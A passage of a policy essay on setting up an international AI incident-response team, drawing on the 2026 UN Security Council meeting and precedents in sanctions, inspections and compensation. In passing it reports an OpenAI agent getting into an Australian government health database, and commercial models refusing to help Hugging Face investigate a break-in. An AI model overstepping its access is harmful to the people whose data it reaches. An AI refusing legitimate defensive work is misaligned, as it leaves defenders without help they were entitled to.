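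On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to get. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) give the main proposals:

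| Speaker | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements on AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, and notice of serious incidents |
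| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did |
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | A single set of global standards, which Britain will pursue as leader of the G20 in 2027 |

These ideas would give a response team better warnings and perhaps something to inspect. The accounts of the meeting mention no request for a body that could enter a country or halt a project over its government's objection. Altman did say that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But a chief executive risks little by inviting regulation that the government at home has just ruled out. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can,"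 he said, as Stanciuc reported.

The opponents had different reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that fears about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and "digital hegemony", and asked countries to promote open-source models. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted any international dialogue to be confined to governments and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A consensus rule would let Russia block decisions in that dialogue, as it already can in the Council.

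Delangue made the most interesting objection to central control, since his company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July break-in. He said the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, a few companies and everyone else, and a few countries and the rest. He wanted open-source tools to spread capability and control more widely. Hugging Face profits from open models, but it also needed one to investigate the attack when commercial models refused. The drawback of his remedy is that no team can recall a model that anyone can download. His objection also challenges the premise that a shared body is safer, since a team with the sole right to inspect the leading models would itself concentrate power.

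Two narrower efforts may get further than the Council. One is a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions. The other is a coalition of governments that continued its work in November, when the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) referred to a "common responsibility" for safe and widely available AI. Campaigners want countries to act separately in the meantime. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asks each country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Excluding a company from a large market is also coercive, but the state that does so acts on its own territory.

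### Who would have to obey

A rule that binds only weak countries is hard to call law. Defenders of the nuclear treaty can reply that unequal inspection is better than none, because every additional nuclear state adds to the danger. That reply is weaker for AI, because computing power is concentrated in two great powers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. High-security biology is more widely spread. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project counted 69 maximum-containment laboratories, operating or planned, in 27 countries. A biological team that exempted the great powers would still have plenty to do, but other countries would resent the exemption just as much.

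Poorer countries would also have little say. The Stimson Center observed of an earlier debate on AI that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. Countries without any seat on the Council can still be harmed. On the day of its 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia had no seat on the Council, which could authorise a response, and no authority over the company's machines in America.

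President Macron told the General Assembly that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open model together (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). That would give smaller states some expertise of their own, but they should also have votes on how a response team is used. A decision to send inspectors could require a majority of all members as well as a majority of those with large AI industries, so that neither those states nor the rest could send the team alone. Assembling both majorities takes time, so this rule suits choosing the team's leaders and setting general triggers for sending it better than deciding on one urgent case.

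The concentration of power in AI companies is also a worry. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI", according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology must never do. The people affected by these companies' decisions never consented to them either. An international team could improve on this without being perfectly representative, but it must also be better than the government regulators who could do the same job.

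### Secret evidence and the rights of the accused

Governments often base accusations on intelligence they won't show anyone. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up the story. American officials had never been able to question him properly. A team would need to see the raw evidence to catch this kind of error.

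The UN has some experience of handling secret accusations against private people. In October 2001 it put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, which froze his money around the world. He could not see the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the European Union had violated his rights by enforcing the listing without giving him a proper chance to contest it, even though the order came from the Security Council. The Council then created an independent Ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's advice to remove a name takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member sends the case to the Council, which must act within 60 days. The UN removed Kadi from the list in October 2012.

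The Ombudsperson is a useful model for a response team, although eleven years is far too long for a company with a halted laboratory. A small panel of judges and scientists with security clearance could examine the intelligence before the team leaves, and publish its conclusion but not the sources. The accused company would get a summary and the right to reply while a halt was in force. In some British cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates challenge secret evidence on a client's behalf, but once they have seen it they may not consult the client freely. This is unfair to the client, but less unfair than having nobody challenge the evidence.

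Researchers who help a response team need protection, because they might lose their careers or be prosecuted for revealing secrets. In 2002, the Security Council let UNMOVIC take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, because they could be in danger if they talked at home. The team's mandate should forbid punishment for cooperating, and offer asylum where that ban would not protect people. It should also let people refuse to answer questions that would incriminate them. Such refusals could slow an urgent search, unless the team can promise not to pass the answers to prosecutors.

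Companies also have reason to fear that a competitor will use the team against them. A laboratory could lose its lead if it had to stop work for a few weeks. A government could complain about a foreign company to protect its national champion, and after the spying through UNSCOM, it is hard to believe that inspectors would never pass on secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars abuse of challenge inspections and lets its Executive Council consider making a state that requests one in bad faith pay for it. An AI treaty could copy both rules. It should also keep rivals' employees off the team and require accusers to disclose any financial interest before a company has to stop work.

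### Review, compensation and immunity

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which made much of Sudan's medicine. The United States said that a soil sample contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, and linked the plant to Osama bin Laden. Outside experts cast serious doubt on the evidence. The factory's owner sued for compensation. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over the attack, because whether the attack was justified was a political question that courts could not answer. A response team with the power to destroy laboratories would eventually destroy one on similarly doubtful evidence.

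Halting a site by mistake would cost much less than destroying its chips. In 2025 an H100 chip cost roughly $2 an hour to rent, so halting 10,000 of them for 72 hours would waste about $1.44 million of computing time. The chips themselves cost around $310 million. Even if 21 sites were halted wrongly for each one halted rightly, compensating all 21 for the lost computing time would cost about $30 million, which governments could afford. This leaves out lost customers and lost ground to competitors, which a company would certainly claim for, but the cost of compensation probably need not stop a team from ordering short halts.

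A workable system of review, combining Buchanan and Keohane's scheme with the lessons of Kadi's case, might look like this:

| Stage | Who reviews | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Cleared judges and scientists | Refuse the request within 24 hours |
| During a halt | The same panel, after hearing the company | Narrow or lift the halt |
| Within six months | Investigators from states not involved | Publish what went wrong and who was responsible |
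| After a claim | An independent tribunal | Order payment from a fund |

The compensation fund must have money before anyone makes a claim. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, had paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants by 2022 because it received a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue. In Kosovo, a human rights panel found in 2016 that the UN mission had violated the rights of displaced families, mostly Roma, who had lived for years in camps contaminated with lead, but the panel could only recommend compensation. The UN instead set up a voluntary fund for community projects, and hardly anyone contributed. A small compulsory levy on member states or large AI companies would be more dependable, although the companies would then be paying for their own insurance against harm caused by their inspectors.

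Immunity would then be easier to defend. To avoid repeating the outcome in Haiti, a new treaty could make immunity conditional, so that national courts regain jurisdiction if the tribunal does not open a case within, say, six months. Individual staff would keep their immunity for honest mistakes but lose it for spying, theft or sexual abuse. Governments might hesitate to lend people on these terms, but the team should not include specialists who would need immunity for such acts.
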